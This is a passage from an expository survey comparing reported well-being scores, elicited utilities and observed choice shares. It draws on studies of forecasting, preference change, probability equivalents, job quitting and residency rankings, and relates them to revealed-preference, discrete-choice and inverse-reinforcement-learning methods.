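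Ratios are especially sensitive to the spacing between points on the scale. When Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed 73 published papers on well-being, most statistically significant effects kept their direction under plausible changes in that spacing, but the size of one effect relative to another, such as unemployment relative to income, varied substantially. To reduce the problem, an observer can tell people to treat the steps between points as equal, or have each person position the points and use those positions as the scores.

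Equal steps in satisfaction need not be equal steps in utility. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) had about 300 people in Britain rate five imaginary lives. The median ratings were evenly spaced at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Participants also considered gambles, such as whether to take the life rated 8 for certain or risk getting either the 10 or the 6. If ratings were utilities, people would accept any chance of the worse life below one in two. The median participant refused a one-in-two chance but accepted one in five. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the drop from 8 to 6 mattered about 2.2 times as much as the rise from 8 to 10. Overall, 79% of participants were averse to risk in this sense. For such people, judging strategies by their expected reported scores makes risky ones look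 better than they are.

People may also use the same scale differently. One person's 8 may be another's 6, which matters when the observer compares or averages their scores. A common remedy is to subtract each person's average score and divide by the spread of their scores, but this moves everyone's zero, so the proportional claim can no longer be tested. Cooper and colleagues instead used *vignettes*, short descriptions that everyone scores. If one person gives an imaginary life a 6 and another gives it an 8, and both understood the description the same way, the difference shows how they use the scale.

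Finally, people may not be scoring what the observer has in mind. *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues, 2021) asked Americans what they had considered when they answered questions about their well-being. For common questions about happiness and life satisfaction, people thought mostly about the present but also somewhat about the past, and they considered their families as well as themselves. Small changes in wording had large effects. Asking about happiness "yesterday" focused people on a short period, and replacing "personal" with "family" well-being shifted their attention to relatives. The translator's question should therefore specify whether a score of 2 describes an unpleasant day's work or the damage to next year's income.

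### Predicted, experienced and missing scores

People have to choose before they know how an outcome will feel, so the observer must decide whether to collect predictions or experiences. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Each evening for a week, 209 people in Australia predicted on scales from 0 to 100 how they would feel the next day, then rated their feelings up to nine times that day. On average, their predictions overestimated their positive feelings by 3.3 points and their negative feelings by 5.7. When they looked back at the end of the day, the overestimate of positive feelings fell to 2.1 points and the overestimate of negative feelings disappeared.

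These errors are small, but the predictions were less accurate about how much days would differ. When someone predicted a day 10 points more positive than usual for them, their momentary ratings were only about 2.6 points higher. Some of this shrinkage probably comes from noise in the predictions. If the translator's expected scores shrank towards 5 by the same factor, the proportional rule would predict 36%, 34% and 30% instead of 45%, 36% and 19%. The exponential rule could still give its original predictions with a larger β.

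The errors can be larger for specific events. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, 42 people who made offers to allocate resources predicted a positive feeling of 7.05 on average if the other side accepted, but reported 6.35 when it did. Psychologists dispute how much of this error is real. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* describes an argument by Levine and colleagues that people can predict their feelings about an event fairly well, and that much of the apparent error arises because researchers ask about feelings in general. If so, naming the event in the question should remove much of that error, so the test should do this.

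Which score to use depends on the kind of utility being tested. Predictions made just before a choice are better for testing decision utility, because people can act only on what they expect. Ratings made during the outcome are better for testing whether people choose what turns out best for them.

Experienced scores are also limited because people can give them only for outcomes they have had. Suppose half of commuters would score a ferry crossing 9, the other half would score it 1, and only the first half take the ferry. The passengers' scores would average 9, but the average for all commuters would be 5. An observer who uses predicted scores can avoid this problem by asking everyone to score every outcome before they choose. An observer who needs experienced scores can pay some randomly selected commuters to take a crossing they would not have picked.

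### How scoring and choosing affect each other

People who score their options after choosing may raise the score of the one they took, to justify the choice. This would exaggerate the agreement between scores and shares. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants and found that choosing shifted later preferences by 0.40 standard deviations.

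All 43 studies corrected for a flaw in older experiments. Izuma and Murayama (2013) warned in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* that this flaw was still common. Suppose someone rates two paintings both 6 and then picks the first. Ratings are imprecise, so the choice suggests they already liked the first painting slightly more. They will tend to rate it higher the second time, even if their preferences never changed.

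The effect of choosing on later preferences may not extend to choices with clear payoffs. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) paired a lottery with an obviously worse or obviously better one, so that participants would choose or reject it for reasons unrelated to their tastes. Participants later chose the first lottery over a third about equally often, whether they had initially chosen or rejected it.

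The obvious remedy is to collect the scores first, but answering questions can change what people do. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found that asking people whether they intended or expected to do something had a small positive effect (0.24 standard deviations) on whether they did it. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* reports smaller effects for health-related behaviour, 0.14 among students and 0.05 among others. Scoring the outcomes of a rush job differs from stating an intention, but it could also make the translator think harder about the 30% chance of failure.

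An observer can detect whether scoring affects choices, or choices affect scores, by randomising which comes first. Cooper and colleagues had some participants rate the imaginary lives before the gambles and others afterwards, and found no systematic differences. A control group that makes the same choices without scoring anything is a stronger check. If its choice shares differ from those of the group that gave scores, the observer can test the rule on the control group's shares using the other group's scores. Because people's tastes differ, the observer has to predict shares from each person's scores and then average the predictions, rather than make one prediction from the average scores.

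### Probability equivalents

People lose nothing by answering a rating scale carelessly, so economists often prefer questions that reward truthful answers. Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, used one such method to measure how much players valued the outcomes of simple games. It turns von Neumann's procedure for measuring utility into a task with real money. For each outcome of the game, the player considers a gamble between a very good result and a bad one, and states what chance of the very good result would make the gamble exactly as attractive as that outcome. This chance is the outcome's *probability equivalent*.

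For example, one outcome might give the player $5 and the opponent $10. The player considers a list of 101 choices between this outcome and a gamble that either gives each player $20 or gives both nothing. The chance of winning the gamble rises from 0% in the first row to 100% in the last, and the player states the row at which they would switch to the gamble. If $20 each has a utility of 1 and nothing for either has a utility of 0, a player who switches at 40% gives the $5 and $10 outcome a utility of 0.4.

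If this question is selected for payment, the experimenter draws one row at random and pays whatever the player chose in it. A player whose true switching point is 40% has no reason to say 30%, because they might then receive a 35% gamble that they like less than the sure outcome. If they say 50%, they might miss a 45% gamble they would have preferred. Healy uses a similar list to measure beliefs, where the player chooses between $20 if an event happens and a stated chance of $20.

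Probability equivalents take account of people's attitudes to risk, which rating scales can miss. Suppose the translator could answer such questions about the jobs, with the outcome scored 9 as the best and the outcome scored 1 as the worst. On a rating scale with equal steps, the outcomes scored 8, 5 and 2 would have utilities of 0.875, 0.5 and 0.125. A cautious translator might instead give probability equivalents of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2. The expected utilities are then

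A: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725

B: 0.7

C: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.

The rush job is now barely better than the routine one. With β set again by the 90% share of A over C, the exponential rule predicts about 50%, 45% and 6%, which is much further from the observed 70%, 22% and 8% than its prediction from the ratings was. The proportional rule gains no support either, because its zero is now the worst outcome on the list, and the observer could have chosen a different zero.

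The method requires the experimenter to be able to deliver the outcomes, which is easy with $5 but not with a successful rush job or a satisfying life. The gambles in Cooper and colleagues' survey were therefore hypothetical. The method also assumes that people treat probabilities as expected utility theory requires. Cooper and colleagues' estimates of risk aversion fell when they allowed for people giving too much weight to small probabilities.

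The questions can also affect how people play. Healy reran most of the games without them and found a significant difference in only one, where two players gain by coordinating but prefer different outcomes. In that game, 93% of the players in one role pursued their favourite outcome when they answered the questions, compared with 63% when they did not.

A probability equivalent also measures an outcome's value regardless of how it came about. In Healy's example, a player can take a safe $5 or try for $100, which they win only if the opponent makes the right move. Someone who takes the $5 and then learns that they would have won $100 may feel worse than someone who tried for the $100 but got $5 because of the opponent's move. Both receive the same money, so both outcomes get the same probability equivalent. Healy doubts that any paid question could distinguish the two outcomes, because the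 experimenter cannot pay a player for a move they did not make. With a rating scale, the observer can describe both situations and ask for a score for each, but nothing rewards an honest answer.

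## What comparisons with reported scores have found

Healy's experiments with simple games come closest to testing whether people choose strategies by their own expected scores. In the main experiment, 150 people each played five two-player games once. For each game, they valued the possible outcomes and estimated how likely their opponent was to make each move. Healy measured the values with probability equivalents, which put money at stake, instead of rating scales. Healy then used each person's utilities and beliefs to calculate which move had the higher expected utility for that person, and compared it with the move they made.

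### Games with elicited utilities

One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma. Both players earn $10 if both cooperate and $5 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns $15 and the other earns $1. Defecting pays $5 more if the opponent cooperates and $4 more if the opponent defects, yet 30% of participants cooperated.

Some of them did so because they cared about the other player's earnings. About a third of participants reported utilities that did not make defection the best move in every case. The counts below come from the 144 people whose answers clearly favoured one move:

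| Move with the higher expected utility | Cooperated | Defected |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 24 | 13 |
| Defect | 21 | 86 |

People cooperated 65% of the time when cooperation had the higher expected utility by their own reported utilities, and 20% of the time when it did not. This supports the ordering claim, but people were far from maximising perfectly, since 21 of the 45 cooperators chose the move with the lower expected utility. Wrong beliefs about the opponent cannot explain most of these cases, because for 18 of the 21, defection had the higher reported utility whatever the opponent did.

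Healy concludes that these 18 probably valued the act of cooperating, apart from the payments it led to. Random error is another possible explanation, and the table gives it some support. Of the people whose reported utilities favoured cooperation, 35% defected, which an attraction to cooperating cannot explain. However, some of those 13 defectors may have reported their utilities carelessly and never wanted to cooperate.

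In a second game, the first player has one move that always pays more, and all 75 first players made it. The second player's best reply to that move earns $15 and the alternative earns $5, but the better reply would earn only $1 if the first player made the other move. A quarter of second players chose the $5 reply. Of the 18 whose answers Healy could analyse, 15 had reported utilities and beliefs that favoured the other reply, and some were certain of what the first player would do. Healy suspects that they were avoiding the $1 outcome, although the utilities they had given it were not low enough to justify this.

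The proportional rule seems to do well here. If utility equals a player's own dollars, a second player who is sure of the first player's move has expected utilities of 15 and 5 for the two replies. The rule therefore predicts that 75% will choose the better reply, which is almost exactly the share Healy observed.

The agreement disappears when the players move in sequence. Healy had 64 other people play versions of the games in which the second player saw the first player's move before replying. The payoffs were the same, so the proportional rule still predicts 75%, but 28 of 30 second players took the $15. If the rule were true, a result at least this lopsided would occur in only about one sample in a hundred. The exponential rule has a similar problem unless β rises when people know the opponent's move. The odds in favour of the better reply rose from about 3:1 to 14:1, but its advantage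 in expected utility can have grown only a little, because most second players in the original version were already fairly sure of the first player's move.

The ordering claim itself fails in a third game, where the players gain by coordinating but disagree about how. One way of coordinating pays the first player $15 and the second $5, and the other pays them $5 and $10. If they fail to coordinate, each gets $1 or $2. Among second players with selfish utilities, 53 held beliefs that favoured giving way to the first player. Their median belief was that the first player would insist with a probability of 90%. In dollars, giving way was then worth

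0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $2 = $4.70,

while holding out for the $10 was worth

0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $10 = $1.90.

Even so, 27 of the 53 held out. First players appeared even more stubborn. Of the 23 who should have given way according to their reported numbers, 20 insisted on their preferred outcome. But the evidence about them is weaker. Their median belief was that the second player had an 80% chance of holding out, and at that probability insisting was worth slightly more in dollars than giving way ($4.60 against $4.20). Healy's conclusion about them therefore depends on the exact shape of their elicited utilities, and a small measurement error could reverse it.

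Healy attributes the behaviour to stubbornness, or to optimism missing from people's stated beliefs. Answering Healy's questions may also have made players in this game more stubborn. When the players moved in sequence, 26 of 28 second players gave way after seeing the first player insist.

Despite these failures, elicited utilities can explain choices that look puzzling in terms of money. Healy also studied the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to end the game with a payout that favours them or to pass. In one version, a player who passes risks losing $1 but may give the opponent $6 more. In 44% of the short stretches of this game that Healy analysed, players' utilities made passing the better move whatever happened next. Players with such utilities passed 90% of the time on their turn. When Healy made passing more costly relative to what it gave the opponent, such utilities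 became much rarer (9%), and over two thirds of the games in the final round ended within two moves.

### Predicted well-being and choice

For decisions too large for Healy's method, such as choosing a career, researchers usually ask people to predict how satisfied or happy each option would make them. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues described two options to 2,699 people and asked them one or both of these questions: which option they would choose, and which would make them happier or more satisfied. The participants were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and 633 students at Cornell University. One pair of options was a job paying $80,000 with about 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with about 6 hours.

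When the same person answered both questions, the answers agreed 83% of the time on average. How often they agreed depended heavily on the decision. These are results for the students, leaving out those who expected no difference in happiness:

| First option or second | Expected to be happier with the first | Would choose the first | Answers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 48% | 47% | 5% |
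| More sleep or more income | 52% | 30% | 24% |
| Selective college or more social one | 56% | 75% | 25% |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 62% | 30% | 38% |

The researchers included the fruit choice as a check because they expected it to depend on little besides enjoyment. The other rows are harder to reconcile with the idea that people choose by predicted happiness and make random errors. If those errors were symmetrical, someone who expected to be happier following an interest would choose it at least half the time. But of the 62% who expected this, more than half (35 of the 62) would choose the practical career. Applying the proportional rule to the choices would give the practical career 2.3 times the value of the interest, although most of the students expected the practical career to make them less happy.

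In all seven scenarios that offered a choice between more money and something else, more people said they would choose the money than predicted it would give them greater well-being. Asking the same people both questions may have encouraged them to give different answers. But this effect can explain only part of the difference, because the average gap between the percentages fell only from 10.8 points to 7.4 when separate groups answered the two questions.

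These choices were hypothetical, and people might choose differently if they had to live with the result. The same team later studied a real decision in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, 2014). American medical students rank the hospital training programmes, called residencies, where they would like to work, and a central system matches them with programmes. The system is designed so that students have almost no reason to misreport their preferences. Shortly after the ranking deadline, 561 students listed their top four programmes for the researchers and rated each from 1 to 100 on expected well-being and on features such as prestige, location and social life.

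One of the well-being questions used a ladder that ran from the worst possible life to the best. Across pairs of programmes, the one a student had ranked higher had the higher ladder score in 65% of pairs, the lower score in 17%, and an equal score in the rest. Expected happiness on a typical day of the residency matched the ranking less often, with 52% of pairs in the same order and 21% in the opposite order. Students gave these scores after submitting their rankings, so some may have adjusted the scores to fit, and the true agreement could be lower.

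The agreement was much poorer for how much one feature mattered relative to another. Benjamin's team extended the exponential rule to whole rankings and estimated the weight of each feature, first from the students' submitted rankings and then from the rankings implied by their well-being scores. Dividing one weight by another cancels β, as it does for tolls and travel times, so the ratios are comparable:

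| Source of the ranking | Weight of prestige | Weight of social life | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted choices | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Ladder score | 0.9 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Happiness on a typical day | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Judging by the choices, ten extra points of prestige would make up for a loss of about 16 points of social life, compared with about 3 points judging by the ladder.

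Scores and choices can agree on most pairs of programmes and still imply different trade-offs between features. A programme that is better on nearly every feature comes out ahead whatever the weights, as long as they are positive. The weights matter when one programme has more prestige and the other offers a better social life. Similar rankings from scores and choices are therefore poor evidence that an observer can recover ratios of utility from choices, or that those ratios would match people's scores.

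### Satisfaction and leaving

Yearly surveys let researchers compare a person's score with what that person does later. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, analysed about 700,000 observations from Britain, Germany and Australia, from periods between 1984 and 2020. People scored their satisfaction with their job, home, partner and health. Kaiser and Oswald then checked whether these people had changed jobs, moved, separated or stayed in hospital by the following year. A hospital stay is often not the person's own choice, but the other three events usually involve one.

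In all three countries, people with higher scores were less likely to leave. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the score predicted what people did better than a set of facts about them, including income, education, employment and family. Kaiser and Oswald also found the relationship when they compared the same person across different years, so it does not arise just because restless people both give low scores and move often. Still, the scores predict only weakly what any one person will do. For job changes in Britain, job satisfaction and a few basic controls explained only about 4% of the variation.

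Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships* reports that 25% of people who scored their job 2 out of 7 went on to quit, compared with 10% of those who scored it 6. The article says they quit within a quarter, but the underlying surveys were a year apart.

Kaiser and Oswald describe the relationship between scores and leaving as fairly close to a straight line, with some curvature. On a straight line between the quitting rates at scores of 2 and 6, each extra point of satisfaction lowers the chance of quitting by just under 4 percentage points. Even on that line, the share of people who stay isn't proportional to their satisfaction. A score of 6 is three times a score of 2, but the share who stay is only 1.2 times as large (90% against 75%). If the two were proportional, nobody would stay at a score of zero, but the line would put that share at 67.5%.

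The proportional rule doesn't require the share who stay to triple, because it also counts the value of the alternative. It predicts that

share who stay = U(job) ÷ (U(job) + U(leaving)).

The surveys did not ask people to score leaving. If leaving has a utility of ⅔ for everyone and a job's utility is its satisfaction score, the rule predicts that 2 ÷ (2 + ⅔) = 75% of people who score their job 2 will stay, and 6 ÷ (6 + ⅔) = 90% of those who score it 6. Both figures match the reported rates exactly. The exponential rule can also match them, with β = 0.27 and a utility of −2 for leaving.

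With only two rates, the data cannot separate the rules. But once each rule has been set to match those rates, it makes different predictions for the other scores:

| Job satisfaction | Quitting on a straight line | Proportional rule | Exponential rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 14% | 16% |
| 6 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 6% | 9% | 8% |

The proportional rule predicts that quitting falls by 15 percentage points between scores of 1 and 2, but by little more than 1 percentage point between 6 and 7. Kaiser and Oswald found that curves were only slightly more accurate than a straight line, which fits the exponential rule better. This is modest evidence against the proportional rule, because most British answers lie between 4 and 7, where the two rules' predictions differ by only a few percentage points.

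The proportional rule's exact match with the two rates also depends on which score is given a utility of zero. If the lowest answer on the scale, 1, has a utility of zero, then scores of 2 and 6 become utilities of 1 and 5. The odds of staying should then rise fivefold, but they rose only threefold, from 3:1 to 9:1.

A proper test would need scores for workers' alternatives as well as their current jobs. Someone who dislikes their job may stay because they have no other offer, and someone who likes theirs may leave for a better one. Assigning the same utility to everyone's alternatives ignores these differences. Even when a low score comes before a resignation, it may not have caused it, because a worker who has already decided to leave may score the job lower for that reason.

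### Mistaken choices or incomplete scores

When someone chooses the option they score lower, there are at least two possible explanations. They may have chosen badly and would be better off following the score, or the score may leave out something they care about, in which case the choice better reflects what they want.

Some psychologists favour the first view. Benjamin and colleagues describe work by Hsee and others, who argue that people give too much weight to things that seem rational or are easy to count, such as pay, and too little to how an option will feel. This would explain why people favoured money more in their choices than in their predictions of what would make them happy.

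When the researchers asked students about any cases in which they had chosen the option with less predicted happiness, only 7% said these choices were mistakes, while 23% expected to regret them. Many participants also said which option they would *want* themselves to choose. In 28% of cases, this differed from what they thought they would choose, which suggests temptation or weak self-control. But other aims still helped explain the choices when the researchers left out those cases, or when they analysed what people wanted to choose rather than what they thought they would choose. People can also be wrong about whether they have made a mistake, so these answers count against the view that such choices are mistakes without refuting it.

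Healy's results suggest specific difficulties more than general carelessness. If some people paid less attention, those who chose against their own reported scores in one game should tend to do so in others, but Healy found no significant correlation for any of the ten pairs of games. People also chose much more consistently when they could see the opponent's move, so part of the problem was probably difficulty reasoning about an opponent whose move they didn't know, or dislike of that uncertainty.

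To test the second view, Benjamin and colleagues asked the students how each option would affect eleven other aspects of life. After accounting for the students' own happiness, they found that sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped most to explain choices. Own happiness was still by far the best single predictor, explaining 38% of the variation in how strongly students favoured an option. Adding all eleven aspects raised this only to 41%.

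The other aspects mattered more for major decisions. In the choice between an interest and a practical career, including them raised the share of variation explained from 24% to 37%. Own happiness, social status, family happiness and sense of purpose all had clear effects on that choice. The students who chose the practical career may therefore have been willing to give up some happiness for other things they valued.

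Disagreements of this kind can stay hidden when the options are far apart. Some of the Denver patients chose three times between a career that would leave a lasting legacy and one with a higher income, with a different income each time. At any one income, an average of 12% chose the option they expected to make them less happy or satisfied, but 22% did so at least once across the three incomes. These figures exclude a small minority whose answers did not change consistently with income. Testing only one version of a choice will therefore miss some people whose scores and choices reflect different trade-offs.

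Another possibility is that the score covers too short a time. Medical residencies are hard work, and students might accept a few miserable years for a happier career. Benjamin's team therefore asked the students to predict their happiness in the first ten years after the residency, in the rest of their career and in retirement. They combined these predictions with happiness during the residency, using the weights that best predicted the students' choices. The trade-offs implied by happiness were still far from those implied by choices. The short time span therefore explains little of the gap, at least if the students could predict their happiness decades in advance.

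An observer who keeps adding aims until the scores match the choices risks making the theory impossible to refute. Herrnstein saw the same weakness in utilities inferred from behaviour alone. Specifying the aims beforehand reduces that risk. For the residencies, the researchers combined six questions about well-being with nine about features of the programmes, and chose the weights to fit the students' rankings. The combined scores still put 18% of pairs in the wrong order.

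### Values attached to the act of choosing

Choices and scores can also disagree when both are accurate, because choosing an option may feel different from receiving it. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) illustrates this with an example adapted from Kőszegi and Rabin. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would feel guilty about keeping it all, so she splits it equally. But she would be delighted if someone else decided to give her all of it.

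An observer who sees Norma choose the equal split will conclude that she would like to be given it. Offering her the chance to hand over the decision doesn't reveal what she would like to be given, because if she knows that the other person will give her all the money, she would feel just as responsible for the result. No further choice would reveal it either, since her choices only show which option she prefers to choose.

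Healy's cooperators may be people like this, in which case their probability equivalents would leave out any pride in cooperating or guilt about defecting. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, second players gave more selfish utilities when the first player had defected than when the first player had cooperated. Healy suspects that many of them waited to see the first player's move before valuing the outcomes. If so, their values for the same payments also depended on how the other player had treated them.

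Bernheim and colleagues tried to measure the value of the act with 2,800 people recruited online. In seven games, each participant chose between two ways of dividing money with a partner. In the first game, the participant could get $2 and the partner $0.50, or the participant could get $4 and the partner nothing. In the last, both could get $2, or the participant could get $2.50 and the partner nothing. A computer also imposed similar divisions. Participants rated how much guilt, pride, fairness, unfairness, financial satisfaction, happiness and overall satisfaction each division brought them, or would have brought them.

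The share of participants choosing the more equal division rose from 32% in the first game to 83% in the last. If utility were a participant's own earnings, the proportional rule would predict 33% and 44%. The prediction for the last game is far too low because participants cared about more than their own earnings.

To capture those other concerns, Bernheim and colleagues made utility a weighted sum of the seven ratings and used the exponential rule to estimate the weights from people's choices. They then applied these weights to the ratings of the computer's divisions. By this measure, people were better off when the computer imposed a division than when they chose the same one themselves, and the difference was larger for the less equal divisions. Choices therefore overstated how much people would gain from being given the more equal division. In some cases people chose the more equal division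 but, according to the estimates, would have preferred the computer to impose the less equal one.

A single happiness score does not solve the problem, even though it can include how the act of choosing feels. Bernheim and colleagues argue that such a score has to combine many feelings, and that the wording of the question affects how much each one counts. They imagine someone whose comfort is 3 for hunger and 6 for tiredness, where higher numbers mean he feels better. He might answer 4 when asked about happiness, which gives hunger twice the weight of tiredness, and 5 when asked about satisfaction, which does the reverse. He may use neither set of weights when he chooses.

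The experiments support this argument. In Bernheim and colleagues' data, the other ratings helped predict choices even after the analysis controlled for happiness and overall satisfaction. In the Denver waiting room, patients' choices conflicted with their predictions in 11% of cases when the question was about life satisfaction and in 17% when it was about happiness.

The games involved only a few dollars, so Bernheim and colleagues also surveyed people about larger decisions. Many said that unpleasant feelings made them put off decisions about money, health and careers. They also expected to feel better about measures such as regular reminders or higher penalties for withdrawing retirement savings early if these were voluntary. Such feelings could affect both how often people choose an option and how good it is for them.

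Combining ratings with choices helps to separate the value of an outcome from the value of choosing it, but still requires a choice rule. Bernheim and colleagues estimated their weights using the exponential rule. They checked that the weights also fit games in which participants could quietly opt out of dividing the money, and they had a separate group give ratings before choosing, in case people adjusted their ratings to justify their choices. These checks make the estimates more credible, but do not show that the exponential rule is correct. If people's sensitivity to differences in utility varied between decisions, as it seemed to in Healy's simultaneous and sequential games, the same choices would imply different weights.

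## Comparing the result with revealed-preference and inverse-reinforcement methods

Economists and computer scientists have developed other ways to infer people's preferences from their choices. A consistency test checks whether any utility function could account for the choices, and yields at most an ordering. Discrete-choice estimation converts choice frequencies into differences in utility. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour, usually over several steps. An observer could apply any of these methods to the commuters, but none would lead to the conclusion that the bridge is worth twice as much as the tunnel because their shares are 60% and 30%.

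### Consistency tests

The economist Paul Samuelson started the revealed-preference approach in 1938 with the condition that someone who picks x when they could have had y should never pick y when they could have had x. A commuter who takes the bridge on Monday and the tunnel on Tuesday, with both open on both days, breaks this condition. Suppose 100 commuters together make 60% of their trips by bridge, 30% by tunnel and 10% by ferry, with all three always open. If every commuter switches between routes, all of them fail the test, but if 60 always take the bridge, 30 the tunnel and 10 the ferry, all of them pass. The shares are the same in both cases, so the observer needs to know who made each choice.

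The test also discards most of the information in the frequencies. Suppose someone chooses A over B with probability p each time, independently. Two of their choices will conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 48% if p is 60% and 18% if p is 90%. Over enough occasions, someone with either probability will fail the test. But an observer who assumes a stable utility with noise would use the difference between 60% and 90% as the main evidence of how far apart A and B are in utility.

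With a short list of options, the observer can explain any reversal by assuming that the person finds the options equally good. Shopping data make the test stricter, because economists assume that people always prefer more goods to fewer. Suppose coffee costs $2 and tea $1 in week 1, and a shopper spends $10 on four coffees and two teas. In week 2 the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends $10 on two coffees and four teas. Each week, the shopper could have bought the other week's basket for $8 and spent the remaining $2 on more coffee or tea, so no utility function that rises with the amount of coffee and tea can explain both purchases.

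In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases fits some utility function of this kind exactly when it contains no such contradiction, including contradictions that run through a chain of several baskets. The theorem also gives conditions on the utilities. For any two weeks s and t,

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at week t's prices − spending in week t),

where u(s) is the utility of week s's basket and λ(t) is a positive number for how much an extra dollar is worth in week t.

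Suppose another shopper faces the same prices, buys two coffees and six teas for $10 in week 1, and buys three of each for $9 in week 2. The week 2 basket would have cost $9 in week 1, so the shopper could have afforded it and prefers the week 1 basket. The week 1 basket would have cost $14 in week 2, more than the shopper spent, so there is no contradiction. Afriat's conditions become

u(2) ≤ u(1) − λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) + 5λ(2).

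Utilities of 2 and 1 for the two baskets satisfy these conditions for suitable λ, but so do 101 and 100, or 100 and 1. The purchases therefore show which basket has the higher utility, but not how much higher it is.

Krishnamurthy's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Revealed Preferences And Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) therefore describes the result as a set of possible utility functions. The monograph applies Afriat's theorem to a "cognitive" radar, first checking whether the radar behaves as if it maximises some utility under a constraint, and then reconstructing that utility. Afriat also proposed an efficiency index for observers who do not want to rule out utility maximisation because of one small mistake by a shopper. The index measures how much of the budget the observer must ignore before the contradictions disappear. For the inconsistent shopper, this is 20%.

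An ordering is not enough for some purposes, such as setting a tax or a tariff, where a government needs to know how much demand will change. A 2025 method called PEARL (Preference Extraction and Reward Learning) combines revealed-preference theory with inverse reinforcement learning to estimate consumers' utility from what they buy. Its developers argue that existing ways to estimate demand either cannot handle large problems or cannot identify the effects of a change in policy. But purchases that satisfy Afriat's conditions are usually consistent with many utility functions, so any method that selects one must add assumptions, such as a particular form for the function or a criterion for the best fit.

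### A single choice

Discrete-choice estimation, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, uses as data the reversals that a consistency test rejects. The analyst usually writes utility as a weighted sum of an option's features, assumes Gumbel errors, and finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. If the crossings differ only in travel time (10 minutes by bridge, 20 by tunnel and 30 by ferry), the exponential rule makes shares proportional to exp(−w × minutes), where w is β times the utility lost per minute. The observed shares are most probable when w is 0.083, giving predicted shares of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. The fit is no longer perfect, because one weight has to account for two independent shares.

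Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning reaches the same numbers from another direction. The observer first works out the average travel time of the commuters' choices:

0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 15 minutes.

Many sets of shares have this average, such as half the commuters on the bridge and half in the tunnel. The observer picks the set with the highest entropy, following Jaynes's principle of assuming no more structure than the data require. The resulting shares are again 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%.

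The two calculations agree because they impose the same condition. The likelihood is highest at the value of w for which the predicted average travel time equals the observed one. Maximising entropy, as before, gives the shares the exponential form. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that this match between likelihood and entropy holds generally.

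For a single choice with exponential noise, discrete-choice estimation and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning are the same model. Both leave β tied to the unit of utility, and both mishandle duplicate options. They differ only in what the noise represents. In economics, it usually represents influences on utility known to the chooser but not the observer, such as a meeting near the tunnel exit. In inverse reinforcement learning, it often represents a tendency to spread choices across options. An observer cannot tell which explanation is right from the choice shares in one menu.

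### Choices that lead to further choices

Many choices open up some later options and close off others. To describe this, both fields use a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, the probabilities of the situations that may follow, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The value of an action is

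Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next situation).

Q includes both the reward an action brings immediately and the later rewards the person expects to follow. Choices depend on Q, so an observer who wants to infer the immediate reward has to separate it from the rest of Q.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, at first for people who always act optimally. Any given behaviour is optimal under many reward functions, including one that gives every action a reward of zero, so Ng and Russell proposed selecting a function under which the observed behaviour earns much more reward than the alternatives. Like Samuelson's condition, this approach has trouble with people who choose inconsistently. Brian Ziebart and others objected, as Rawat and Rust describe, that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the listed features always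 miss something the person cared about. There may then be no single reward function under which the observed behaviour is clearly best.

Ziebart and colleagues instead used maximum entropy, choosing the most spread-out probability distribution over routes that matched the observed totals of features such as distance and travel time. Rawat and Rust report that the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in a held-out sample of taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh. They also describe a version for Google Maps that used 110 million trips to estimate 360 million parameters and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. These are good results for predicting and recommending routes, but many different reward functions could have produced the same predictions.

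Economists had already arrived at the same equations. In 1987 John Rust studied when a bus company replaced its engines, a problem in which keeping an old engine saves money now but risks a breakdown later. Rust assumed that a Gumbel shock affects the reward of every action, and that the manager sees the current shocks before choosing. The exponential rule then applies to Q, and the value of a situation before the shocks arrive is

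V(s) = ln(sum of exp(β × Q(s, a)) over all actions) ÷ β.

This *soft maximum* is higher than the largest Q whenever there is more than one action, because the manager can take whichever action the shocks favour.

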